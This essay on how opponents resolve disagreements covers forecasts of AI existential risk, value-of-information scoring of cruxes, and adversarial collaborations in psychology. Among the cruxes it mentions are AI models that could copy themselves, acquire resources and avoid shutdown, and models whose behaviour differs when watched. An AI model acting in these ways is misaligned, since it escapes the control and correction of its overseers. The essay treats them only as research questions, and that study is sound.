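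The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI risk in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, and the group's mean fell while its median rose.

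Misunderstanding does not explain the result well. In a survey at the end, participants gave the best arguments for both sides, and their accounts of the other side's case largely matched that side's own. For example, both groups said that the sceptics' case rested on how many things would have to go wrong, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how little evidence supported the theory. This is an easier test than Collins's, in which an outsider has to pass for a colleague among specialists, and three of the concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group. Still, after weeks of work, the two groups could state each other's arguments but remained about 20 percentage points apart.

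### How much one answer is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues scored every crux by its "value of information", which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. In one example, a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent, and a possible crux has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's forecast drops to 6.2 percent. If it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7 percent.

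The forecast therefore has a one in five chance of falling by 18.8 points, to 6.2, and a four in five chance of rising by 4.7 points, to 29.7. These changes average to zero, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25, the current forecast. This must be true for anyone whose forecasts are consistent, because a person who expected the answer to lower their forecast on average would already have a reason to lower it today.

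The average movement is always zero, so it cannot show which questions are worth asking. What the participant can expect is to become less uncertain. The score uses a logarithmic penalty, in which a forecaster loses −log *q* after giving probability *q* to whatever happened. Someone whose forecast is *p* expects to lose

H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

This is zero for a person who is certain and highest at 50 percent. The value of information is the drop in expected loss from learning the answer:

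H(0.25) − [0.2 × H(0.062) + 0.8 × H(0.297)].

With logarithms to base 10, this comes to 0.244 − 0.232, or about 0.013. A perfect oracle, which would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen, would remove the whole 0.244, so the crux is worth about 5 percent of an oracle. The best available question was worth roughly the same to the median concerned participant and nearly 10 percent of an oracle to the median sceptic.

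The team chose logarithms because many of the forecasts were tiny, and they thought a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent. Comparing each question with an oracle also makes the two groups easier to compare, because people who are nearly certain expect to learn little from any question, even if they are wrong. For example, a sceptic at 0.1 percent cannot expect more than a one-in-ten chance of news that would raise the forecast to 1 percent without contradicting that forecast, since a one-in-ten chance of 1 percent already accounts for the whole 0.1 percent.

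### When two people can expect to converge

The answer to a question can inform both people without bringing them closer to agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues measured convergence separately, with a score called "value of discrimination". It compares how much two people disagree now with how much they can expect to disagree once they know the answer.

The best shared crux was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the score with the pair ranked in the middle for this question, a sceptic and a concerned participant given the aliases Blake and Yael respectively.

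| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of the METR finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if METR finds it | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To average the two possible gaps, the team needed one probability for the finding, so they took the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which gives 22.17 percent. Weighting the gaps by this probability gives an average of about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 because they calculated that disagreement would shrink by 5.35 percent on a logarithmic scale, then reduced the original 22.7-point gap by that percentage. On either calculation, waiting years for the answer to their best question would narrow the gap by about one point on average.

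Blake and Yael can expect to converge, even though each expects their own forecast to stay the same on average, because they assign different probabilities to the crux finding. Yael's probability gives an expected gap of 22.7 points, the same as today's. Blake's gives 20.9 points, because Blake thinks Yael will probably get the reassuring answer. The compromise probability lies between theirs, so it gives an expected gap between those two figures.

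Two people who assign the same probability to a crux can never expect resolving it to narrow the gap between their forecasts. Neither expects their own forecast to move on average, and because they average over the same probabilities, the average difference between their forecasts can't shrink either. CFAR's rule that the two people must disagree about B as well as A is therefore a mathematical requirement. Both sides may still learn a great deal from an experiment whose result they predict with equal confidence.

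Rosenberg and colleagues also give an imaginary case that comes close to a perfect double crux. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and Bob puts it at 40 percent. Both would say 90 percent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 percent if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, which Alice puts at 1 percent and Bob at 44 percent. Learning whether it happened would bring them almost into agreement, and the question scores 99.3 percent of the maximum. Alice and Bob already accept nearly the same if-then statements, which is what Sabien counts as success.

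The METR finding would raise Yael's forecast by nearly eight percentage points and Blake's by 0.02 points. The typical sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1 to 1 percent, but gave the finding only a 1 percent chance. Most of the expected convergence therefore comes from the possibility that METR finds nothing and the concerned group lowers its forecasts slightly. That result can't be confirmed until the deadline at the end of 2030. Even so, the METR question, counting both versions, was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The runner-up was best for seven.

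Some questions would push people further apart. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, among them Christiano, Soares, Ngo and Shah, would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30 percent and would drop to 15 percent if they did and rise to about 34 percent if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would keep the same estimate either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to change their minds, so the expected result was a wider gap between Riley and Claire.

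### What divided the two groups

The median answers to six of the questions show how differently the groups would respond to the same news. Each median was taken separately and often comes from a different person, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no |
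|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| Median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Experts accept an in-principle theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% |
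| Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence | 14% | 0.15% / 0.1% | 65% | 21% / 21% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% | 10% | 20% / 23.8% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants probably thought that anything able to persuade people whose reasoning they trusted would persuade them too, rather than that they would simply follow their peers. The median sceptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers changed their minds, while the concerned group would learn a little if superforecasters did.

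Apart from that, the two lists of best cruxes did not overlap. The concerned group cared most about alignment research, war between major powers and dangerous abilities in AI models. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everyone, and whether AI systems would seek power in practice, for example by swinging an election without being told to. Research on one group's main uncertainty would often not change the other group's view.

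Demonstrated danger was the main exception. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments for AI risk but said they would respond to real systems that supported those arguments. Concerned participants said they would worry less if years of progress produced no such systems. The details of the demonstration mattered, though. Four peer-reviewed examples of instrumental convergence in AI models had no value for the median person in either group. One concerned participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and another said everything depended on who judged them. Many experimenters could produce a paper like that within months, but these answers suggest it would change few minds.

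The cruxes rested on a disagreement about how to reason. Sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps and started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on a chain of theoretical reasoning, and they started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that both sides were multiplying probabilities but starting from opposite lists. Sceptics listed what had to go wrong for humanity to die out, and concerned participants listed what had to go right for it to survive. With five independent steps at 50 percent each, the sceptics' method gives about a 3 percent chance of extinction, while the other gives about a 3 percent chance of survival. Answering a forecasting question about 2030 would not show which list to start from. Ngo and Yudkowsky had failed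 to resolve the same disagreement over long arguments two years earlier, and it reappeared here among people who had mostly never worked on alignment theory.

The groups agreed on more than a reader would expect from their headline numbers. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant an 88 percent chance, that AI would surpass people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. Sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and concerned participants a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad within the next thousand years. But concerned participants put most of that risk before 2100, and sceptics put most of it later. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

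Some of the gap also depended on the question's wording. A commenter on the institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of any kind, and found the focus on extinction misleading. But the two sides still disagreed when they forecast whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, with medians of 1 percent and 32 percent.

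### The cruxes that have come due

One of the questions appears to have resolved four years early. Participants forecast whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. Under the rules, a panel of researchers at the funder must confirm that prompts to an AI system produced the key pieces of the solution.

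The sceptics had given this a 20 percent chance, and the concerned group had given it 10 percent. The Bayes factor is therefore 2 in favour of the sceptics' forecast, though this is only one question. Neither group expected such a solution to change the risk much. The sceptics' median risk estimate was 0.12 percent with a solution and 0.10 percent without one, while the concerned group's was slightly lower with a solution than without.

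Yudkowsky and Snider interpreted the proof after it appeared, but participants in the 2023 study had said in advance how a solution would change their opinions, so anyone can now check whether their opinions change as they said. However, these were ten-minute forecasts about a solution "by 2030", and participants did not say what they would think if one came as early as 2026.

Another early check comes from the 2022 tournament, where the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median specialist expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the specialists did. This counts in the specialists' favour on the speed of AI progress in mathematics, while the Riemann proof counts slightly in favour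 of the sceptics in the later study, though neither is much evidence about extinction.

Most of the 2023 questions will resolve by 2030, showing which group made better short-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far to trust that group's estimate for 2100. A good record over the next few years is evidence of good judgement about AI, but forecasters can predict benchmarks well and still have the wrong theory of what happens when AI systems outperform people. Christiano and Yudkowsky faced the same difficulty when they looked for near-term predictions that would separate their views.

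### Whether people know what would change their minds

Both double crux and the scoring method depend on people predicting their own reactions, and the study gives some reason to doubt that they can do this accurately. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would not change their forecasts much. Several then lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers had started to pay attention.

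Their answers also depended on how long they thought. One question was about two AI-caused disasters in close succession, the second much larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37 percent. After about an hour of work, the median was 17 percent, below the group's starting point, and individual answers ran from 6 to 90 percent. People can agree on the wording of a crux and still have different events in mind. Perhaps some participants imagined that the disasters would shock governments into action, while others took them as proof that nobody was in control.

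Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether anyone is good at this kind of conditional forecasting. They dropped 2 percent of the answers as logically inconsistent. With 22 participants, they could not reliably rank most of the questions, but the METR question was one of the few that reliably ranked high.

### Using the method between theorists and experimenters

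Most of the sceptics in the study were generalists with no technical background in AI, while the concerned group included more than one kind of safety researcher. A typical agent foundations researcher and a typical experimenter would probably both have qualified for the concerned group. The finding that the best crux closes about 5 percent of the gap is therefore weak evidence of how far two alignment researchers could narrow a disagreement.

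Theorists and experimenters might do considerably better, because much of what they argue about concerns the next few generations of AI models, so they can choose a nearer question. An event in 2030 can reveal only so much about 2100. Suppose a theorist gives a 30 percent probability, and an experimenter 80 percent, to the claim that a company's present oversight methods will still work on models two generations ahead. They consider testing a series of existing models to see whether the difference between watched and unwatched behaviour grows with capability.

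The theorist thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it grows, and would change their forecast from 30 percent to 15 percent if it does and 65 percent if it doesn't. The experimenter thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it grows, and would change their forecast from 80 percent to 40 percent if it does and 90 percent if it doesn't. Either result would narrow the gap between them from 50 points to 25. These numbers are invented, but each person needs to write down only three such numbers to find out whether a proposed experiment is worth running for this purpose. If the theorist's forecast would stay at 30 percent whatever the result, both would know before anyone spent money on the experiment that it wouldn't change the theorist's mind.

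The study's most direct warning for theorists comes from its question about an in-principle solution to alignment. Both groups gave such a solution a 5 percent chance. It would have cut the concerned group's median risk estimate from about 24 percent to 2 percent, but it would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate. The sceptics had an extra reason to ignore the solution because the concerned team would have picked the experts who judged it. Experimenters in alignment know more about theory than superforecasters do and may take a proof more seriously, but a theorist who hopes to persuade them with one should first ask them what they would conclude from it.

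## Joint experiments by opponents and what they have settled

When two researchers disagree about a question whose answer matters to both, and one runs the experiment alone, the other can usually find a fault in it afterwards. In an adversarial collaboration, they do the whole study together. Psychologists have done this since at least 1988, mostly on questions much narrower than the future of AI. A few of their disputes ended in an answer both sides accepted, but most did not.

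### Kahneman's case against critique and reply

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method "adversarial collaboration". Researchers more often argue by publishing a critique, a reply and an answer to the reply. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, Kahneman called this "angry science". Critics typically reduce a position to a caricature, refute its weakest argument and declare the whole position destroyed. Authors rarely concede anything when they reply. Kahneman hated these exchanges so much that he stopped answering hostile papers.

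His other reason was that even honest researchers bias their work by intuitively choosing experiments likely to support their view. An opponent pushes for experiments whose results are likely to embarrass them. Two camps working separately can therefore gather honest evidence for incompatible theories. According to American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025), the reward system makes this worse because it favours novelty and gives researchers little reason to publish null results or repeat one another's studies.

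Kahneman did not expect the method to change many minds. Decades earlier, he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, had disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. When the result came out as he had predicted, she would find a plausible way to fit it to her theory within minutes. He did the same when her tests of his view went against him. He called this sudden cleverness the "15 IQ point benefit".

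He attributed this to the direction in which people reason. Before an experiment, they reason from their theory to a result. Their theory would predict the unwelcome result only with an extra assumption they haven't thought of yet, so they provisionally concede that this result would count against them. Once they know the result, they can work backwards from it and find the missing assumption much more easily. They then sincerely believe that their only mistake was thinking the experiment was a fair test.

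Such an assumption may also be correct, as Gribov and Pontecorvo's was about solar neutrinos. But their idea led to a new measurement that could have refuted it. In an adversarial collaboration, anyone who explains a result away should likewise have to propose a new measurement that could refute their explanation.

### The procedure

Psychologists have developed the procedure over several projects, few of which followed every step. Some of the advice below comes from participants whom Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025).

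1. Choose the opponent. Both people must be able to admit that they might be wrong, want to know why their results differ, and not dislike each other.
2. Appoint an arbiter, a neutral person trusted by both sides who settles design disputes and often runs the analysis. The arbiter also keeps the records, because people later argue about exactly what they predicted.
3. Write an agreement that covers the design, each side's predictions, the rules for excluding data and stopping, and a promise to publish whatever happens. Kahneman's protocol adds that both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and that each may propose one more experiment. A side that thinks of a new explanation after losing then has to test it.
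4. Preregister the agreement by posting it as a dated public record before collecting any data.
5. Pilot the materials on a few people, to find out whether they understand the instructions and whether the task is far too easy or too hard.
6. Run the study in both sides' laboratories, or in neutral ones, as the consciousness collaborations did.
7. Analyse the data blind. One arbiter in the survey ran the analysis and wrote up the results without knowing which condition was which.
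8. Publish one paper with separate comments, in which each side explains what it now believes. Kahneman's protocol gives the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish.

### Two disputes that ended in one answer

Gary Latham and Miriam Erez studied how goals affect performance at work. Erez had found that people performed better when they helped set a goal than when someone assigned it to them, while Latham had found little difference. In 1988 they published what appears to be psychology's first adversarial collaboration, with Edwin Locke, another specialist in goals, as mediator.

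*It Was Science at Its Best*, a column from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes how Latham and Erez each reviewed the other's studies, then met with Locke to list every difference that might explain the results. Erez had worked in Israel and Latham in North America, where people might value group decisions less. Erez had used discussions among five or six people, while Latham's participants had talked to a single supervisor or experimenter. Latham also thought that Erez's tasks seemed less important to the people doing them.

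They also compared what they had said to the people who were assigned goals. Latham had thanked them, explained who wanted the work done, and told them that the goal was "difficult but attainable". Erez had told them only what score to reach and how long they had. Their published papers left out these details, so neither had learned of the difference by reading the other's work.

Latham and Erez planned two experiments, with two more if needed, and ran all four at the University of Washington and the University of Maryland. They found that an assigned goal worked as well as a jointly set one if the experimenter explained and encouraged it. Erez's brief instructions were the main reason for the conflict. Most of the other differences had little effect, or affected people's commitment to the goal but not their performance. The paper also disclosed mistakes the experimenters had made. The experiments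 settled the central disagreement, but others remained in the separate comments.

Kahneman himself took part in the other clear success. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year, based on more than 450,000 survey responses. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness keeps rising well beyond $200,000. He had collected 1.7 million answers from 33,391 employed Americans, whom he prompted on their phones to rate how they felt at that moment. On average, each doubling of income went with about the same gain in happiness.

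In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth and Kahneman began with what they could agree on, with their co-author, the psychologist Barbara Mellers, as facilitator. Both accepted that they had tried to measure the same thing, that Killingsworth's sliding scale was the more sensitive measure, and that his finding about the average was right. They also accepted that Kahneman's plateau was real, so it ought to appear somewhere in Killingsworth's data. They guessed that it applied only to an unhappy minority.

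They expected the plateau to begin at around $100,000 after adjusting for inflation, so they measured how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income below and above that figure. They did this at several points between the least happy people and the happiest. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, and the second figure was too small to distinguish from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slope hardly changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it, which neither man had expected. The flattening among the least happy people and the steepening among the happiest largely cancelled out in the average, which is why Killingsworth had found a straight line.

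Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because their survey used yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether the person had smiled a lot. People with high incomes gave the happy answer 89 percent of the time, so the scale could not distinguish happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth and colleagues compare it to a test of mental functioning that nearly all healthy old people pass, which can measure dementia but not intelligence. The survey had similarly measured unhappiness rather than degrees of happiness.

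Kahneman and Killingsworth settled this dispute between themselves, but Deaton took no part, and Killingsworth and colleagues warn readers not to assume he agrees. The differences are also small, with median happiness only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. The team tested its explanation on data Killingsworth had already analysed, so confirming it on a fresh sample would give stronger support. Killingsworth and colleagues also say they were lucky, because social scientists can't normally expect two studies to match so closely even when their hypothesis is right.

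In both cases, the two findings that seemed to contradict each other were correct. Latham and Erez had given different instructions, and Kahneman's survey had picked up only one part of the population. Nobody had to admit that their data were wrong, only that they had generalised too far. Each pair also had evidence that both people trusted, though Latham and Erez had to produce theirs together. A dispute in which one side's effect doesn't exist is much harder to end this way.

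### Results that fitted nobody's theory

Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig collaborated to study a famous error. People read a description of Linda, who is outspoken and cares about social justice, and then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging how well Linda resembled each kind of person. According to *Adversarial collaboration dispute protocol*, Hertwig thought they were reading "and" in a different sense from the one the experimenters intended.

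Mellers acted as arbiter, and in 2001 the three published their experiments, which tested whether the error goes away when people estimate frequencies, such as how many out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. Kahneman recalls that the work took a long time and was sometimes unpleasant, since he and Hertwig both wanted to win and didn't entirely trust each other. They argued about exactly which predictions they had committed to. Some predictions on each side failed, and Kahneman describes the results of all three of his early experimental collaborations as messy and incoherent. He reports that he and Hertwig ended with mutual respect and a better protocol, but he doesn't report an answer that both accepted, so the experiments at best clarified the dispute.

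Kahneman came to think that messy results were desirable, because if neither side will concede, readers learn most when the experiment exposes weaknesses in both theories. The longest project of this kind supports his view. It brought together three research groups with three established theories of working memory, the small amount of information that a person can keep in mind while using it.

Doherty, Belletier and colleagues (2018), in *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory*, report four of the project's experiments. People memorised a series of letters, waited ten seconds and then recalled them. In some trials they spent the ten seconds checking sums such as 3 + 5 = 8. In some they also had to repeat "ba" twice a second, which makes it hard to rehearse the letters silently. The groups all expected some interference between the tasks, so finding it would not have shown which theory was better.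 They had to predict the size of each effect and how the effects would combine. Their preregistered predictions for memory in the first experiment were as follows.

| Theory | Cost of checking sums | Cost of repeating "ba" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple components: separate mental systems store and process information | Small | Medium | Sums do more harm during repetition |
| Time-based resource sharing: attention refreshes memories when it is free | Medium | Large | The two costs add up |
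| Embedded processes: both tasks share a limited focus of attention | Large | Large | Sums do less harm during repetition |

The groups defined a small effect as 0.2 times the typical difference between individuals, a medium one as 0.5 and a large one as 0.8. They also removed a difference in procedure that might have explained their earlier conflicts. A list of six letters is easy for some people and too long for others, so laboratories that give everyone the same list may get different results from different volunteers. Doherty's team first found the hardest level at which each person scored at least 80 percent, then ran the experiment at that level. They tested 32 students in Britain and 32 in Switzerland on the same model of laptop.

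Across the four experiments, sums and repetition both consistently impaired memory, while remembering letters had little or no effect on the sums. Each theory predicted only part of this pattern. The groups had also struggled to derive predictions from theories stated mostly in words. The embedded-processes group had to build a simple mathematical model for the experiment, and guessed that people would divide their attention equally between the tasks. When a prediction that depends on such a guess fails, the theory's supporters can reasonably blame the guess rather than the theory.

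The project went on for several years. In *How Do Scientific Views Change*, Cowan, Belletier and colleagues (2020) conclude that senior researchers usually don't abandon their theories, but that the theories become more alike because they must all explain the same growing body of evidence. The outcome therefore counts as "narrowed". Robert Logie, who led one of the groups, suspects that some of the conflict was never real. In *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* (2023), he argues that rival theories may address different levels of explanation, and that debates continue because competing laboratories rarely work together. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, a later review by supporters of one of the theories, praises the project for making researchers study one another's models in depth.

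### A clear result that left the losers unconvinced

Several laboratories had reported that people remember more words if they first move their eyes from side to side for 30 seconds. The proposed explanation was that the movements activate the two halves of the brain in turn and improve communication between them. *The effect of horizontal eye movements on free recall* (Matzke, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 2015) describes a test by three sceptics and two proponents, with a sixth psychologist as referee.

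The procedure was close to the ideal. Both sides agreed on a typical experiment for the field, wrote down their predictions and posted the agreement online before testing anyone. Volunteers studied a list of words, then watched a dot that moved from side to side, moved up and down or stayed still, and then wrote down all the words they could remember. The team also tested the well-known finding that people recognise a word such as "cat" faster after seeing "dog". This effect appeared as expected, so critics could not easily blame a failure to find the eye-movement effect on a badly run laboratory.

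Both sides agreed to test at least 20 people in each group, to check the Bayes factor every week, and to stop when it reached 10 in either side's favour. They analysed 73 people. Those who had moved their eyes from side to side recalled 10.9 words on average, compared with 13.0 for up-and-down movements and 15.3 for none. The side-to-side group did worst, although the proponents had expected it to do best. The Bayes factor for the main comparison was 15.4 in the sceptics' favour.

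Someone who had been 90 percent sure of the effect should then have dropped to about 37 percent, and only someone who had started above 94 percent should still have thought the effect more likely than not. The proponents wrote that they were "not convinced by a single failure to replicate", though they had become more cautious and thought the two sides were slightly closer. The referee, who had not had to settle any disputes during the study, agreed that the debate was still open.

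The proponents responded with a new analysis of 18 statistically significant results from earlier studies. If researchers had obtained these only by trying different analyses until one worked, few of the p-values should have been far below the usual threshold of 0.05. Eight were below 0.01, so the proponents concluded that selective reporting could not be the whole explanation. They acknowledged that one research group had produced seven of the 11 strongest results, which weakened the argument. The argument was an example of Kahneman's 15 points, since the proponents looked for it after they had seen the result, but it was reasonable.

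The proponents could also have objected to how the Bayes factor represented their view. The team had used a standard default, which gave half its probability to improvements larger than one standard deviation. That is a very large effect for psychology, and someone who expected a small one had less reason to abandon that view after a poor result. Replication Index's *Bayesian Statistics in Small Samples* (2015) criticised the study for replacing a prejudice against the null hypothesis, that there is no effect, with a prejudice in favour of it. Matzke and colleagues did try other assumptions. The evidence weakened as the assumed effect got smaller, but it never favoured the proponents.

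A flaw in the design gave both sides another way to explain the result without changing their minds. The sceptics collected the data, and the experimenter knew which group each volunteer was in, so the sceptics' expectations might have influenced how hard the volunteers tried. Both sides named this as a possible explanation. They could have ruled it out by hiding the groups from the experimenter.

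Later work by outsiders has mostly supported the sceptics. Roberts, Fernandes and MacLeod (2020), in *Re-evaluating whether bilateral eye movements influence memory retrieval*, found weak evidence for the effect in one experiment and evidence against it in a larger one. *On the Effect of Bilateral Eye Movements on Memory Retrieval in Ageing* reports no benefit in either younger or older adults. Kahneman thought adversarial collaboration could advance a science in this way even if the opponents never changed their minds. When researchers protect a theory with one excuse after another, others eventually notice, and students choose other topics.

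### What 29 participants said afterwards

Isch and colleagues searched for every published adversarial collaboration with new data and added a few others they knew of, including one whose members had given up on a joint paper. They contacted all 87 people involved in 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects answered, including three arbiters.

Most participants found the work harder than an ordinary project because they had to argue over every choice of method. But when asked about personal conflict, they most often reported none. Most thought the resulting study was better than their other work, and nobody thought it was worse. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, nine of them only in particular circumstances, such as with a carefully chosen opponent.

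About 34 percent of survey respondents said someone had changed their mind, 24 percent said no one had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds. One arbiter who had worked on several projects had never seen anyone change their mind completely, but said no result so far had justified it. In that arbiter's experience, the results tended to show that both sides had exaggerated.

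The question behind the 34 percent was whether "either of you" had shifted, so participants could answer yes without having changed their own minds. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved towards them. Five people complained that their opponent had not moved far enough, and nobody said that the results had favoured the opponent.

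That last finding could mean that the experiments produced no clear losers, that people whose theories did badly ignored the survey, or that the losers saw the result as a draw. Isch and colleagues can't tell which, because they asked people to recall their earlier beliefs instead of measuring beliefs before and after the experiments. Future teams could easily measure any change by having each member write down a probability at the start and again at the end.

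The survey also missed the people most likely to have had a bad experience. Nobody from an abandoned project replied, and the search would not have found most projects that collapsed before publication. About ten of the 29 people who replied reported a change of mind, but another 58 were contacted and didn't answer. The share for the whole group would be 11 percent if none of those 58 would have reported a change of mind, and 78 percent if all of them would have. The survey is good evidence that people who finish these projects are glad they did, but it doesn't measure how likely someone starting a project is to finish it.

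### How a joint experiment goes wrong

Most failures show early signs, often before anyone has collected data. Past teams used some of the remedies below, and participants and researchers have suggested the rest.

| What goes wrong | Early sign | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The leading defenders of a theory refuse to take part | They prefer to write a critique, or their colleagues urge them not to join | Recruit people who have worked with them |
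| The experiment cannot separate the theories | Each side can explain every possible result | Predict the size of each effect and how effects combine |
| The losing side explains the result away | A side accepts the test quickly but won't write down what it would conclude from losing | Agree in advance on a follow-up experiment for each side |
| One side rejects the method | Someone says that results of this kind are not real evidence | Agree on the best available measure before discussing results |
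| The people running the study influence it | They know which participants are in which group | Use a neutral laboratory or hide the groups |
| The project stalls | Deadlines slip, and the arbiter has to negotiate with each side separately | Give junior researchers on both sides a reason to finish |

Kahneman admitted to the fourth problem. When he listed the positions he would never give up, he found that most were preferences about methods and styles of theory that he had held since his early twenties. He accepted a challenge to his theories only if the experiment was done his way. His opponents often disliked his style of research, so no single result could make his work compelling to them.

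### Which conditions hold in alignment

Some practical conditions are better in alignment than in psychology. Two groups can run the same model on the same test questions thousands of times and check every answer. They can avoid the flaw in the eye-movement study with almost no effort, by using a program to hide from the graders which model produced which answer. Hidden differences in procedure also matter for AI models. In the emergent misalignment study, the results depended on why users had asked for insecure code. Two experimenters with conflicting results could easily overlook a difference like that, but they could find it the way Latham and Erez did.

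A theorist and an experimenter don't usually have conflicting results, though. Erez and Latham each brought a series of experiments, and Kahneman and Killingsworth each brought a large dataset. An agent foundations researcher is more likely to bring a definition or an argument. The working-memory groups were in a similar position, since they had to add guesses to their theories before they could predict anything, but they had decades of experiments to guide them. If Altair joined a collaboration now, before his theory makes strong claims, it would mostly test the assumptions he added to get predictions, and if those predictions failed, he could fairly blame the assumptions.

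The two groups also disagree about methods, as Kahneman did with his critics. Altair has doubts about present models, so he could accept every measurement in a joint experiment on them and still think he had learned nothing about agents. Killingsworth and Kahneman avoided this problem by agreeing at the start on which measure was best. A theorist and an experimenter would likewise have to agree, before either saw the result, that some property of existing models bears on the theory.

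The best outcome in psychology was usually that each side was right under different conditions. Alignment researchers could similarly find, for example, that the experimenter is right about models up to some level of ability and the theorist is right beyond it. This would help only if they could determine that level. If it is higher than any existing model has reached, both could accept the answer and still disagree about whether the next model is safe.

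Joint experiments can also be slow. The working-memory groups needed several years, and Kahneman and Treisman published their experiments eight years after their talks. AI companies replace their models within months, so an agreement about one model could be out of date before the paper appeared. Predictions about how a measurement changes across a series of models would last longer, because researchers could test them on each new model.

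Christiano, Irving and others have done both theoretical and empirical work, so they could act as arbiters. But many of them have taken public positions or run organisations whose funding could depend on the answer, so each side would have to decide whether to trust them on the particular question. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers behind the participant survey, expects adversarial collaboration to be most useful in what he calls the "murky middle", where the conditions for testing theories are poor but not yet hopeless, according to iiab.live's *Adversarial collaboration*. A claim about how the behaviour of existing models changes as they become more capable probably belongs in that middle. No experiment the two sides could run today would show who was right about what the first superintelligence will want, so that question falls outside it.

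## Bets, blind contests, panels and joint statements

Opponents who can't design an experiment together, or can't wait years for one, can bet on a future event or send predictions to an organiser who holds unpublished answers. They can also make their case to a panel of outsiders, or meet and write down what they agree on. Most of these formats require fewer resources than a joint experiment, but most also resolve less of the disagreement.

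### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky's talks in 2021 led them to bet credibility rather than money on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly six-problem contest for the world's best school students. Christiano set out the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave no more than an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, for which Yudkowsky offered no number.

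Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for a better question to bet on. Yudkowsky listed events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, or the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano did not expect that much spending until after people had faced the alignment problem. He was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before the world ended. Christiano would therefore have had to pay him just before then, on some arbitrary signal.

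Only the olympiad remained. Christiano called it a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and warned that it would provide little evidence about the nature of intelligence or whether AI progress is smooth.

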